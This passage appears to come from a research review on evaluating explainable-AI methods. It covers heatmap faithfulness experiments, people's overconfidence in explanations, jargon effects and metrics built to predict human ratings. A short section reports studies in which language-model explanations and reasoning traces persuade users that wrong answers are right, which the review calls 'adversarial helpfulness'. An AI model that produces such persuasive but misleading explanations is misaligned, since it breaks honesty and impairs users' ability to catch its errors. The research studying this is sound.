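Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, studied ratings, performance and metrics together. They divided 166 people into groups that saw heatmaps from LIME, Grad-CAM or guided backpropagation. Baer and colleagues report that the three kinds of measure did not agree on which method was best. That is some evidence against treating the measures as interchangeable, but agreement would not have proved much, because two unrelated measures would rank the same method first a third of the time by chance.

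### Feeding aliens

Metrics for counterfactuals can also conflict. *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2022) tested which of two competing properties helps people more. Participants played a game in which they tried to make a pack of aliens grow by feeding it leaves from five plants. They were not told that more leaves from the second plant helped only in combination with one or two leaves from the fourth or at least four from the fifth.

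After every second round, the game showed participants what they could have chosen for a better result. One group saw the closest counterfactual, which changed their own choice as little as possible. The other group saw only combinations that occurred in the model's training data. Kuhl and colleagues call these "plausible", meaning realistic rather than convincing. The closest counterfactuals score well on proximity, and the realistic ones score well on closeness to the data.

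The group shown the closest counterfactuals did better than the group shown realistic examples, although Kuhl and colleagues had expected realistic examples to teach people more. Among the 74 people analysed, the closest-counterfactual group had significantly larger packs in the last two of the 12 rounds, by 0.69 and 1.10 standard deviations. This may be because a small change to one's own choice is easier to understand than a completely different meal.

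The size of this advantage is uncertain. Each round multiplied the existing pack by a growth rate between 0 and 2, so a slightly better choice early on could grow into a large difference by the end. The group that did better correctly classified 2.85 of the five plants as relevant or irrelevant, against 3.21 in the other group, which was not a significant difference. The groups also rated the feedback as similarly helpful, at 3.70 and 3.64. In this game, proximity was therefore the better predictor of how people performed, but this could not have been inferred from their ratings.

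### What these comparisons leave open

The heatmap studies share a design problem. Each compared a handful of existing methods, which differ in more than their metric scores. Grad-CAM produces smooth patches, for example, while a plain gradient scatters dots over the image. If people do better with Grad-CAM, it could be because it is more faithful or just because it is easier to read. Baer and colleagues add that the methods' metric scores were often close, in which case even a perfect metric would predict only small differences in performance.

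People could also often succeed at these tasks without the explanations. Nguyen and colleagues found that participants often judged labels correctly even when the heatmap missed the object, presumably because they could see the object themselves. The leaf task was harder, but people who trained without explanations still predicted 70 per cent of the model's answers after the first five examples. The alien game avoids this problem because participants have no prior knowledge of alien diets, but it compared only two kinds of counterfactual.

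Baer and colleagues describe three studies, led by Morrison, Spitzer and Cabitza, in which people classified birds, identified architectural styles or solved logic puzzles with correct or deliberately wrong explanations. The wrong explanations made people's decisions worse, perhaps by changing how far they trusted the AI system. A bad enough explanation therefore does harm, but developers usually choose between methods that score, say, 0.70 and 0.85, rather than between a correct explanation and a nonsensical one.

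### Setting faithfulness to exact levels

To test differences of that size, Baer and colleagues needed explanations that differed only in faithfulness, and curves that people could not interpret unaided. They made each curve from a random walk, a line that drifts up and down in small random steps, and added a peak somewhere for class A or a valley for class B. The peak or valley took up 30 of the curve's 200 points. The random walk had bumps of about the same size, so participants could not tell which one mattered without the heatmap.

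The heatmap showed participants where to look on the curve, but the highlighted position didn't indicate the class. They had to examine the curve at that spot and work out that peaks meant one class and valleys the other. They practised on 20 curves, seeing the AI's answer after each one, before the 20 test curves.

Baer and colleagues had built the curves and simulated the AI, so they knew the correct explanation exactly. They reduced its faithfulness by sliding the highlighted region sideways, which left its size, colours and smoothness unchanged. Chance accuracy was .50.

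| Faithfulness | People | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | People who could state the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | .690 | .237 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | .625 | .179 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | .544 | .131 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | .525 | .125 | 2 |

Accuracy fell as faithfulness fell, and the drop from 100 per cent to either 70 or 55 was clearly significant. Nothing else about the heatmaps changed, so this is the best evidence so far that faithfulness itself affects what people can do with them.

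### Small drops and missing drops

The steps between neighbouring levels are harder to interpret. In an ordinary significance test, a significant result is evidence that accuracy dropped. A non-significant result is ambiguous, because accuracy may not have dropped or the study may have been too small to detect a drop that did occur.

Baer and colleagues therefore added a *non-inferiority test*, which starts from the opposite assumption, that accuracy dropped by at least .10. That is two more mistakes in 20 curves, and they chose it in advance as the smallest drop worth worrying about. The test statistic is:

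*t* = (change in accuracy + 0.10) / standard error

A large *t* means that the observed change is well short of a .10 drop, relative to its standard error. Between 70 and 55 per cent, accuracy changed by −.019 with a standard error of about .026, so *t* is (.10 − .019) / .026, or about 3.1, and the researchers could rule out a drop of .10 or more. Between 100 and 85 per cent, accuracy changed by −.066 with a standard error of about .042, so *t* is only about 0.8, and they could not rule out a drop that large.

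| Step in faithfulness | Change in accuracy (95% confidence interval) | Significant drop? | Drop of .10 or more ruled out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% to 85% | −.066 (−.148 to .017) | No (*p* = .059) | No (*p* = .206) |
| 85% to 70% | −.081 (−.142 to −.019) | Yes (*p* = .006) | No (*p* = .267) |
| 70% to 55% | −.019 (−.070 to .032) | No (*p* = .232) | Yes (*p* = .001) |

The evidence on the step from 100 to 85 per cent is inconclusive, since it is compatible with three extra mistakes in 20 curves and also with no loss at all. If the true drop is .066, a study would need about 125 people in each group, not 51, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. This gap is unfortunate because Baer and colleagues consider differences of this size plausible between real explanation methods.

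People's accuracy stayed flat as faithfulness fell from 70 to 55 per cent. Baer and colleagues interpret the overall pattern as a threshold somewhere between 100 and 70 per cent, below which further losses of faithfulness make little difference. A simpler description is that accuracy at 70 per cent was already so close to chance that it had almost no room to fall. Dropping all the way to chance would have lowered it by only .044, less than half the .10 margin, so the test was almost certain to rule out a meaningful drop.

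A heatmap covering 70 per cent of the right region was nearly useless, perhaps partly because participants had to discover the rule as well as apply it. A displaced heatmap also highlights some of the curve beside the peak or valley, and Baer and colleagues note that this could give people a coherent but wrong idea, such as that the AI was responding to a rising or falling trend. People who already knew the rule might have coped better with the same error.

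### Two groups of participants

People who saw fully faithful heatmaps had an average accuracy of .690, but few of them scored near that average. Their scores formed two clusters, one at high accuracy and one near chance. Of the 51 participants, 23 got at least 16 of the 20 curves right. With 70 or 55 per cent faithfulness, nobody got more than 15. Lower faithfulness seems to have reduced the number of people who worked out how to do the task, rather than making everyone slightly worse.

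Baer and colleagues cannot say why so many people failed with a perfect explanation. Some may have misunderstood what the heatmap was for. When asked what pattern the AI used, 23 people across the four groups described only the highlighting, saying, for example, that the AI "focused on the hot areas". The difficulty also resembles the one with the foxes, since the heatmap showed which areas the AI had used but not what it had detected there.

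Predicting the AI and explaining it were partly separate abilities. Of the 23 people who did well with fully faithful heatmaps, 12 correctly described the rule, nine described a wrong one and two reported no pattern. Some may have learned to link a shape with a class without being able to put it into words. At 85 per cent faithfulness, 17 people described the rule correctly, but only eight of them got at least 16 curves right. A metric validated against one measure of understanding might therefore do worse against another.

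People's sense of understanding was less sensitive to faithfulness than their accuracy was. The share who agreed that they understood how the AI worked was 59 per cent with fully faithful heatmaps, 40 per cent at 70 per cent faithfulness and 37 per cent at 55 per cent. From the highest level to the lowest, that share fell by just over a third, while accuracy above chance fell from .190 to .025. At the lowest level, about 18 people thought they understood the AI, but only two could state its rule.

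Ratings were related to accuracy mainly when the heatmaps were fully faithful. In that group, the correlations for the five statements ranged from .28 to .43, while most were near zero at lower levels of faithfulness. Even with fully faithful heatmaps, ratings were almost unrelated to accuracy among people who scored below .80 (−.15 to .10). Splitting people by score narrows the range and so weakens any correlation, and these groups were small. But if the pattern holds, developers could rely on users' ratings only after establishing that the explanations were faithful, and they would often be collecting the ratings to find that out.

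### Reading a gain in faithfulness

Some gains in a faithfulness score can help users much more than others. In this experiment, raising a method's score from 55 to 70 per cent would have been a large gain on the metric but hardly improved users' predictions of the AI. An equal gain from 70 to 85 per cent raised their average accuracy by .081. A correlation between scores and performance averages over such differences, so a study of existing methods could find a weak correlation even if faithfulness has a strong effect in part of the range.

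Developers cannot yet use these levels as targets. Baer and colleagues measured faithfulness as overlap with a known region, but developers usually rely on metrics such as deletion, and nobody knows which deletion score corresponds to 85 per cent overlap. Real heatmaps also go wrong in ways other than shifting one region sideways, such as scattering importance over many places.

The simulated AI was also always right, so a faithful heatmap pointed to the feature that separated the classes. If a model has learned a shortcut, people might dismiss a faithful heatmap instead of learning from it. Baer and colleagues suggest varying the correctness of the AI and of the explanation separately, which would show whether a faithful explanation still helps people when it reveals a fault in the model.

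## Does a highly rated explanation help the person who rated it?

Researchers who distrust metrics can ask people to rate explanations, but this works only if people can tell whether an explanation has helped them. Baer and colleagues found that some people who saw badly misplaced heatmaps still thought they understood the AI. Psychologists had already found similar misjudgements about everyday devices and scientific explanations, and several recent experiments have looked for them in people who use AI.

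### How does a zip work?

Many people think they know how a zip works until they have to explain it. Rozenblit and Keil (2002) called this the *illusion of explanatory depth*. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their method. Participants learned a seven-point scale by studying examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then used it to rate how well they understood 48 items, such as zips and can openers. They wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of the items worked, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. They also re-rated their understanding.

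People rated themselves higher before writing their explanations than afterwards. They overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts (such as national capitals), film plots, or procedures such as cooking pasta. *It doesn’t matter if you are in charge of the trees* (Körner, Schütz and Petersen, 2024) found this illusion again for devices in three preregistered studies with 607 people in total.

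One possible cause is that people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how its parts work. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that "How does this work?" can be a request for either. Someone pairing a phone with a speaker wants instructions, not an account of radio waves. The refused applicant would make the same mistake if she thought that knowing her $14,000 target meant she knew how the bank's model decides.

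Rozenblit and Keil's participants rated their own knowledge, not an explanation they had just read. But questionnaires about AI explanations often ask people whether they now understand the system, and people usually answer without first having to explain anything. Reading or watching an explanation may not correct the illusion either. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* notes that learners seem especially likely to overestimate their understanding when someone explains things to them, as in an online video.

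### Adding a brain scan

An explanation can also become more satisfying without becoming more informative. Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008), in *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, tested this with good and bad explanations of psychological findings. One of these findings was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble taking another person's point of view. The bad one was that people make more mistakes when judging what others know, which only restates the finding. Some participants also read that brain scans linked the effect to circuits in the frontal lobe, which adds nothing to either explanation.

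The participants were 81 novices, 22 students in a neuroscience class and 48 experts. All three groups preferred the good explanations to the bad ones. Adding irrelevant neuroscience made the bad explanations more satisfying to the novices and students, but not to the experts. It also made the good explanations less satisfying to the experts.

In a later experiment with 322 people, *Deconstructing the Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* found that length and neuroscience independently made explanations more satisfying. Pictures of brains seem to matter less. Farah and Hook (2013), in *The Seductive Allure of “Seductive Allure”*, found little evidence that they are unusually persuasive, and pointed out that Weisberg and colleagues had not tested pictures.

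Neuroscience probably does make explanations more appealing, but only slightly. Scurich and Shniderman (2014) wrote in *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations* that most attempts to replicate this effect had failed. In their own experiments, people found neuroscience persuasive when it supported what they already believed and criticised the identical study when it did not. A later meta-analysis by Bennett and McLaughlin combined 60 experiments with 13,800 participants and found a mild but highly significant effect on laypeople. The effect was stronger when people rated their satisfaction than when they gave jury verdicts or judged how convincing an explanation was.

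In *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment*, Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024) found a different result among 887 German science students. Each student rated one explanation from −2 to 2. Adding neuroscience lowered the average rating of the good explanation from 0.83 to 0.28 and barely changed that of the bad one (from −0.04 to 0.07). The classroom experiment used a single example, and the results varied a lot from year to year. In their online study of 430 people, neuroscience raised ratings mostly among people with less expertise, and it did not raise ratings of bad explanations significantly more than ratings of good ones.

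### Jargon that seems to fill a gap

Technical terms have a similar effect. Cruz and Lombrozo (2025), in *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, ran nine experiments with 6,698 people. In one example, participants rated explanations of why some sweets give off sparks when crushed. A circular explanation was that crushing the sweet "can result in visible light". The jargon version also mentioned colliding "charged leptons" and "electromagnetic waves". Other participants read explanations that gave some or all of the steps between crushing and light. The table shows how jargon changed the average ratings, depending on whether it was added to the text or replaced part of it.

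| Original explanation | Satisfaction, jargon added | Satisfaction, jargon replacing text | Comprehensibility, jargon added | Comprehensibility, jargon replacing text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circular | +0.68 | +0.40 | −0.10 | −0.48 |
| Minimal | −0.02 | −0.31 | −0.60 | −0.94 |
| Complete | −0.08 | −0.39 | −0.55 | −0.83 |

Jargon made only the circular explanations more satisfying, raising their ratings by 0.68 points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.51 to 0.84), or a little over a third of a standard deviation. Without jargon, circular explanations averaged 2.81 for satisfaction and complete ones 4.40 in a separate experiment, so the increase was about two-fifths of the difference. A researcher who asked only about satisfaction would conclude that jargon improved the circular explanations, even though it never made any explanation more comprehensible.

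Cruz and Lombrozo think people notice the gap in a circular explanation and assume that the jargon fills it. In their experiments, people saw fewer gaps in circular explanations with jargon. The effect also occurred with invented words, such as "dryholysis" in place of "hydrolysis", so people cannot have been learning from the terms. Jargon also made the source seem more expert, even when the explanation was complete, but it did not make complete explanations more satisfying.

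Jargon in a circular explanation impressed people less after they had to explain the phenomenon themselves. Before they tried, they rated a circular explanation with jargon about 1.1 points more satisfying than one without. Afterwards, the difference was about 0.5 points. A follow-up question that people could not answer from the circular explanation had a similar effect.

Writing an explanation also helped people judge their own ability. In a subsample of 374 people, only 22 per cent of the explanations that people wrote after reading jargon contained any jargon. The writers of the other 78 per cent estimated, both before and after writing, how good their explanations would seem to others. Only the estimates they made after writing reliably tracked the ratings that other people later gave. On average, people underrated their own explanations in every condition, although Cruz and Lombrozo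 had also expected those who read jargon to overrate theirs.

People may have good reason to find jargon satisfying. Cruz and Lombrozo suggest that a technical term can stand for expert knowledge, and that jargon may remind people to defer to experts. This defence is weaker for AI explanations, since nobody may have checked that the term describes what the model did. If the bank wrote that "your risk-weighted profile falls within the decline band", the applicant might find this more satisfying than "we refused you because our model refused you", but it would not help her any more in deciding what to do next.

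### Confident about the wrong goal

In *Proxy tasks and subjective measures can be misleading in evaluating explainable AI systems* (2020), Buçinca, Lin and colleagues found that people's stated trust and preferences did not predict how well they made decisions with the AI's help. Neither did their results on artificial tasks, such as predicting the AI's output. Forward simulation is therefore also a limited test, because an explanation can help people predict a model without helping them decide when to follow it.

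In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025), Towers, Du and colleagues compared people's ratings of explanations with how well they identified a software agent's goal from them. They trained four agents by trial and error to play the video game Ms. Pac-Man, each with a different goal: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life as fast as possible. They then gave 100 people four kinds of explanation and asked each person, four times per kind, which goal the agent had. Guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time.

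| Explanation | Correct answers | Correct when confident or very confident | Rated understanding (1 to 5) | Rated ease (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar moment in training | 53.0% | 57% | 3.56 | 3.23 |
| Forecast of the next 40 steps' rewards | 34.9% | 37% | 3.01 | 2.61 |
| Sentence describing the next move | 28.7% | 28% | 3.50 | 3.06 |
| Heatmap of what influenced the next move | 22.5% | 24% | 3.23 | 2.72 |

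People thought they understood the sentence almost as well as the video, but they identified nearly twice as many goals with the video. They were confident or very confident in just over half of their 1,600 answers. Only 38 per cent of those answers were correct, compared with 31 per cent of the rest.

The reward forecast got the lowest ratings but the second-highest accuracy. This is weaker evidence against ratings than it looks, because most of the advantage came from the agent that tried to lose a life. It was the only agent with negative rewards, so people could recognise it from a minus sign. For the other three goals, accuracy with the forecast was close to chance.

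Towers and colleagues also report that individuals' ratings of ease and understanding did not correlate with their accuracy. But each person's accuracy was a score out of four, which depends heavily on luck. If everyone had been equally good at using the video, luck alone would have produced a variance of about 1.0 in these scores, and the actual variance was about 1.35. That suggests a reliability of roughly a quarter. With that reliability, a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as about 0.25. The comparison between the sentence and the video is more trustworthy because it averages 400 answers for each.

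### Fluent text and reasoning traces

Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, tested whether well-written explanations improve decisions. Their model forecast a French household's weekly electricity use. Language models turned the forecasting model's SHAP scores into short texts, using a procedure whose output had scored 4.0 to 4.8 out of 5 for quality in earlier work. The five experiments produced 2,730 judgements, all made by language models (GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1) rather than people.

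| Task | Accuracy without text | Accuracy with text | Confidence without text (1 to 5) | Confidence with text (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate how wrong the forecast is | .417 | .392 | 3.81 | 3.92 |
| Same task, repeated | .450 | .479 | 3.81 | 3.95 |
| Same task, text about a different week | .450 | .458 | 3.81 | 3.90 |
| Predict how changed inputs affect the forecast | .533 | .579 | 3.97 | 4.00 |
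| Estimate the error after five examples with text | .364 | .405 | 3.57 | 3.57 |
| Recognise normal inputs as reliable | .950 | .983 | 3.98 | 3.99 |
| Recognise corrupted inputs as unreliable | .300 | .150 | 3.82 | 3.89 |

The text did not significantly improve accuracy on any task, though modest gains remain possible. On the first task, for example, the confidence interval includes effects ranging from roughly halving the odds of a correct answer to raising them by about 50%.

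Lukassen and colleagues conclude that text makes the reader more confident regardless of its content. The evidence comes mainly from the experiment that included text about the wrong week. In that experiment, matching text raised confidence significantly (*p* = .002), while the effect of text about the wrong week fell just short of significance (*p* = .051). In the other experiments, the text itself had no significant effect on confidence.

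The result for corrupted inputs is clearer. Lukassen and colleagues altered the household's past consumption so that it looked too low in winter and too high in summer, then ran the forecasting model on the altered data. The language models recognised the problem in 30 per cent of cases without the text and 15 per cent with it. The texts described the SHAP scores as if they made sense, so they could be faithful to the forecasting model and still obscure the errors in its inputs.

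These results may not carry over to people. Lukassen and colleagues think people might be even more susceptible to fluent text, but they did not test this. Their results show what happens when a reader gets a high-scoring text, but they didn't compare good texts with poor ones, so we can't tell whether a higher score makes any difference. They cite work by Shymanski and others in which human users found *placebic* explanations, which have the form of an explanation but no useful content, as satisfying as ones they could act on.

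*Explaining Too Much* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence from people about *reasoning traces*, the intermediate text that some language models write before answering. The study gave 559 people ten problems like those in the American law-school admission test. Participants saw the AI's answer alone, the answer with a summary of the trace, or the full trace followed by the answer.

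People who saw summaries performed about as well as those who saw only the answer, but they trusted the AI significantly more and found it more pleasant to use. Full traces from a model with especially verbose output made performance worse. People in every condition substantially overestimated how well they had done. This overestimation was linked to how pleasant they found the AI but not to how much they trusted it. Fernandes and colleagues take this as a sign that people mistake ease of reading for success.

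Greater trust would be justified if people had trusted the AI too little. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) addresses this possibility by looking at wrong answers, and finds that reasoning traces and their summaries can make wrong answers harder for users to detect.

### Persuading people of wrong answers

*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) cites recent studies by Palta and others and by Fan and others, which found that a language model's explanation of its own answer often persuades people even when the answer is wrong. Ajwani and others call this *adversarial helpfulness*, because the explanation makes a wrong answer look right. Lukassen and colleagues attribute the persuasion found by Ajwani's and Fan's teams to fluency and framing.

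Expertise may protect some readers from being persuaded by flawed explanations. Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest that a medical explanation full of technical terms may convince a layperson, while a doctor spots the flawed reasoning. This fits the neuroscience experiments, in which experts were not fooled. But many people ask an AI system about subjects they don't know well, where they are least able to judge its reasons.

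Persuading people can still improve their decisions on average if the AI is usually right. The language models in Lukassen and colleagues' last experiment show how this could happen. With the text, they accepted 98.3 per cent of normal inputs as reliable instead of 95, and 85 per cent of corrupted inputs instead of 70. If *q* is the share of inputs that are corrupted, then:

change in overall accuracy = 0.033 × (1 − *q*) − 0.15 × *q*

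The change is positive when *q* is below about 18 per cent. The gain on normal inputs is uncertain (*p* = .08), but the calculation shows how an explanation that only reassures people could pass a test in which the AI rarely fails. The harm would appear only when someone needed to overrule the AI. Lukassen and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Bansal and others in which explanations made people accept more wrong recommendations without improving their joint performance with the AI.

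### When ratings are informative

Ratings do sometimes track benefit. Weisberg and colleagues' participants preferred good explanations to circular ones, and people who played Towers and colleagues' game gave the highest ratings to the video, which helped them most. With the video, the answers they were more confident about were also generally more likely to be right. They got 31 per cent of their "unconfident" answers right, 56 per cent of their "confident" ones and 60 per cent of their "very confident" ones. (Four of the five "very unconfident" answers were also right, but five is too few to matter.) With the sentence about the next move, only 21 per cent of "very confident" answers were right.

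People's confidence may therefore be most informative when the explanation contains what they need for the task. Similarly, ratings in Baer and colleagues' experiment tracked accuracy mainly when the heatmaps were faithful.

Asking for ratings later may make them more informative. Cruz and Lombrozo's participants judged circular explanations more critically after they had tried to explain the phenomenon or answer a question about it. A bank could first ask applicants what balance they would need, then ask how satisfied they were with its letter. Answers to the first question would also measure performance directly, so the rating would matter less as evidence of understanding.

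Satisfaction could still matter because people may ignore explanations they dislike. Participants in an experiment usually have to look at the explanation, while a bank's customer can throw the letter away. A rough estimate of the benefit to all customers is:

average benefit = share of people who use the explanation × average gain among those who use it

Suppose a detailed explanation improves its readers' decisions by 10 percentage points but only half of customers read it, while a friendlier one improves them by 6 points and 90 per cent read it. Averaged over all customers, the benefits are 5 and 5.4 points, so the friendlier explanation helps slightly more. The experiments described here did not measure how many people would choose to read an explanation, so they do not show how often a more satisfying explanation makes up for a smaller benefit by attracting more readers.

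Satisfaction can also make people stop looking for information too early, and Cruz and Lombrozo suspect that jargon may have this effect. An applicant who is satisfied with the letter about her "risk-weighted profile" has less reason to ring the bank and ask what balance would have been enough.

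## Can a metric be built to predict human judgement?

Surveys are slow and standard metrics are poor substitutes for human ratings, so some researchers have fitted new metrics to existing ratings. Most of these metrics do better than guessing but worse than a human rater. The most promising results come from predicting a single person's choices.

### From ratings to a score

The method has four steps:

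1. People rate a large number of explanations.
2. Software represents each explanation as a list of numbers, such as its metric scores or the output of an image-recognition network.
3. A statistical model learns to predict the ratings from these numbers, usually by minimising the squared difference between predicted and actual ratings.
4. Researchers test the model on explanations it has not seen.

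A model may predict human judgements of new heatmaps from a familiar algorithm but fail when the algorithm, subject or group of raters is new. Liedeker and colleagues followed the same steps to combine seven counterfactual metrics, but had only about 22 counterfactuals to train on.

### Predicting ratings of image explanations

Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues had far more data in *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations* (AAAI 2026). They used 20 methods to explain how classifiers had labelled 1,000 images. Most drew heatmaps, while others listed concepts that had influenced the label. Twenty-four trained annotators provided about 633,000 ratings, with five people answering each of six questions about an explanation.

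The resulting metric is called the PASTA-score. Software lays the heatmap over the image and passes the result to a vision-language model, a network trained to match pictures with text. This model turns the picture into a list of numbers, and a small second network uses these numbers and the image's label to predict the most common of the five ratings. For concept-based explanations, the software first writes the concepts into a sentence.

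Kazmierczak and colleagues tested the score on images and explanation methods that were not in its training data. The table shows rank correlations with the most common rating for one of the best versions of the score and for a randomly chosen annotator.

| Question | PASTA-score | One annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Is this how I would explain the label? | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| Can the explanation be trusted? | 0.49 | 0.84 |
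| Is it easy to understand? | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| Would people of any background understand it? | 0.22 | 0.74 |
| How much did it change after a slight change to the image? | 0.21 | 0.85 |
| How much did it change after a strong change to the image? | 0.20 | 0.79 |

The comparison favours the annotators, because each annotator's own rating is one of the five used to find the most common rating. Even so, a correlation of 0.50 leaves about three-quarters of the variation unexplained, and the score is a weak indicator of whether people find an explanation easy to understand.

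In their 2024 preprint, Kazmierczak and colleagues also compared the PASTA-score with an earlier benchmark, which measured how closely heatmaps resembled those of a program that imitates people. They call the two rankings consistent. Guided backpropagation came last of three methods in both, but RISE scored clearly higher than Grad-CAM on the benchmark, while Grad-CAM had a slightly higher PASTA-score (3.150 against 3.113).

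The PASTA-score measures plausibility. Its first question is whether the explanation matches the annotator's own. The score's calculation doesn't use the classifier, so it cannot detect an unfaithful heatmap.

### Learning what one person is willing to change

Choudhury and colleagues built a metric for individual users. In a pilot study, 20 people chose between pairs of counterfactuals for a refused loan. The researchers had guessed how hard each feature is to change and weighted proximity accordingly, but people chose the counterfactual with the better weighted score only 36 per cent of the time. One participant, for example, would rather move from the private sector to a government job than borrow less.

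The researchers therefore recruited 43 people for a study with two one-hour interviews, and 41 completed both. In the first interview, each person chose between two counterfactuals in 25 loan scenarios. A Bradley-Terry model, which infers strengths from pairwise choices, then estimated how willing that person was to change each of five features. The features a person was less willing to change got larger weights *w* in this formula:

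weighted proximity = Σ *wᵢ* × |*xᵢ* − *x′ᵢ*| / rangeᵢ

In the second interview, participants chose between two counterfactuals, one that scored better on ordinary proximity and one that scored better on proximity calculated with their own weights. They chose the personalised one 80.2 per cent of the time. The interviewers also made the suggested changes steadily larger until the participant rejected them. One person would not aim for a credit score above 780, because that would take years of on-time payments.

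Choudhury and colleagues combined these findings in the Acceptability and Weighted Proximity (AWP) model. The model discards any counterfactual that exceeds one of the user's limits, then picks the remaining one with the lowest weighted proximity.

The refused applicant in the bank example can either raise her balance by $10,000 or raise her balance and income by $5,000 each. If balances range from $0 to $40,000 and incomes from $0 to $200,000, ordinary proximity is 0.25 for the first option and 0.125 + 0.025 = 0.15 for the second, so the second is closer. If she finds income much harder to change, and income has a weight of 8 and balance a weight of 1, the second option scores 0.125 + 8 × 0.025 = 0.325. The first still scores 0.25, so AWP selects it. But if she could not save more than $8,000, AWP would exclude the first option and select the second.

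AWP correctly predicted 84.4 per cent of choices, but that is 27 of only 32 cases. The researchers started with 369 scenarios and kept those in which both options were within the person's limits, because otherwise the choice was trivial. The remaining cases therefore test the model's weights but not its limits. With so few cases, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 68 to 93 per cent. Choudhury and colleagues also warn that the model may be overfitted, because they designed it using the same data.

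The 80.2 per cent result is stronger evidence, because it covers 615 choices and the weights came from an earlier interview. But the loans were imaginary and had five features, and a bank would have to ask each customer a series of questions to get the weights. The limits are easier to get, because a customer can state them.

### Predicting satisfaction from other ratings

Domnich, Veski and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities*, report much higher accuracy on a different task. In the dataset they used, 206 people rated 30 counterfactuals for overall satisfaction and seven other qualities. After excluding ten people, they predicted each person's satisfaction from that person's ratings of the other seven qualities.

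A linear regression explained about 76 per cent of the variation in satisfaction, and about 72 per cent on counterfactuals that were not used to fit it. The strongest predictors were feasibility (how realistic the suggested changes were) and trust (the belief that the changes would work). One extra point on either six-point scale was associated with about 0.36 points more satisfaction. Without these two predictors, the regression still explained 58 per cent of the variation.

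This model cannot replace raters, because its inputs are also ratings, while a computed metric has to start from the explanation itself. Someone has to read a new explanation and judge seven of its qualities before the model can predict how satisfied that person is with it.

The seven ratings also aren't independent evidence about satisfaction. An earlier paper on the same dataset, *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2024), suggests that people form one overall impression of each explanation, which affects all their ratings. Some people also rate everything higher than others do. Both tendencies make satisfaction easier to predict, but they don't show what caused it.

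The results are more useful as a guide to what a metric should compute. Feasibility matters a lot, and AWP shows one way to estimate it from a person's own limits. The results for complexity are harder to use. Domnich and colleagues conclude that more detail need not reduce satisfaction, but their scale ran from "too simple" to "too complex", with the ideal in the middle. A straight line cannot represent a preference for the middle, and their charts show that satisfied people mostly gave ratings near the middle of the scale.

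### Withholding decisions with poor explanations

A predictor of ratings could also stop an AI system from showing people bad explanations. Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Cannot Explain*, propose that a model should withhold its prediction and pass the case to a person when it cannot offer a satisfactory explanation. Their program, REX, estimates the quality of each explanation from its attribution scores and metrics of faithfulness and stability. If the estimate is below a chosen threshold, the system withholds both the prediction and the explanation.

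REX was tested on real opinions. People who knew about football rated 1,050 explanations of how the players' positions had affected a model's estimate of how likely a shot was to score. Five people rated each explanation, and an average below 3 out of 5 counted as low quality.

The researchers measured success by the probability that a predictor ranks a random high-quality explanation above a random low-quality one, so guessing would score 0.5. REX scored 0.64. An adapted version of PASTA scored 0.53, but it lacked the image-processing network, so its score is weak evidence of how well the original would perform.

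A score of 0.64 is modest, especially given that Stradiotti and colleagues had removed the explanations on which raters disagreed most. REX scored higher on five datasets with simulated judgements, from 0.67 to 0.99, but the researchers had computed those judgements partly from the same faithfulness and stability scores that REX receives as input.

### Asking a language model to judge

A language model can rate explanations without further training on ratings. In *XAI-Arena* (Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 rated explanations from five methods, including SHAP, LIME and counterfactuals. It was prompted to answer as a machine-learning developer, data scientist, manager or end user, and scored eight qualities, such as clarity and faithfulness, from 1 to 7. Its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.693 with those of 48 human participants.

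That is higher than PASTA's 0.50, but the studies used different explanations, questions and raters, so the difference doesn't show that language models are better judges. *Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning Explanations?* (2025) compared how people and language models judged explanations of a flower classifier. It concluded that the models could assess subjective qualities effectively but were not yet ready to replace human judges.

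The model's faithfulness ratings are the least trustworthy. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues compared them with a removal metric on SHAP and LIME explanations and found a correlation of −0.127, though valid ratings should correlate positively. The faithfulness ratings did correlate with stability, at 0.66 to 0.75, but they note that this may be partly because SHAP scored higher on both.

The prompt also named the method that produced each explanation, and the method accounted for about 87 per cent of the variation in faithfulness ratings. The ratings may therefore partly reflect SHAP's reputation in the language model's training data. Like a human rater, the language model could not check what drove the output.

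### Scoring descriptions of a network's features

Researchers also use language models to score descriptions of what happens inside a network. They often start with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks the network's internal activity into many separate features. Ideally, each feature is active for one concept. A language model reads passages that activate a feature and writes a description, such as "words about boats". (These internal features are different from the input features in the loan example.)

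*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes two main ways to score such a description. In *simulation scoring*, another language model reads the description and predicts how active the feature will be at each word of a text. The score reflects how well these predictions match the real activity. In *detection scoring*, the model only predicts which passages activate the feature, which takes far less compute.

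Both are versions of forward simulation with a language model in place of the person, so they measure performance rather than predict ratings. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark that uses detection scoring, cites a 2024 study by Paulo and others that found that language models' judgements in this task correlated with people's.

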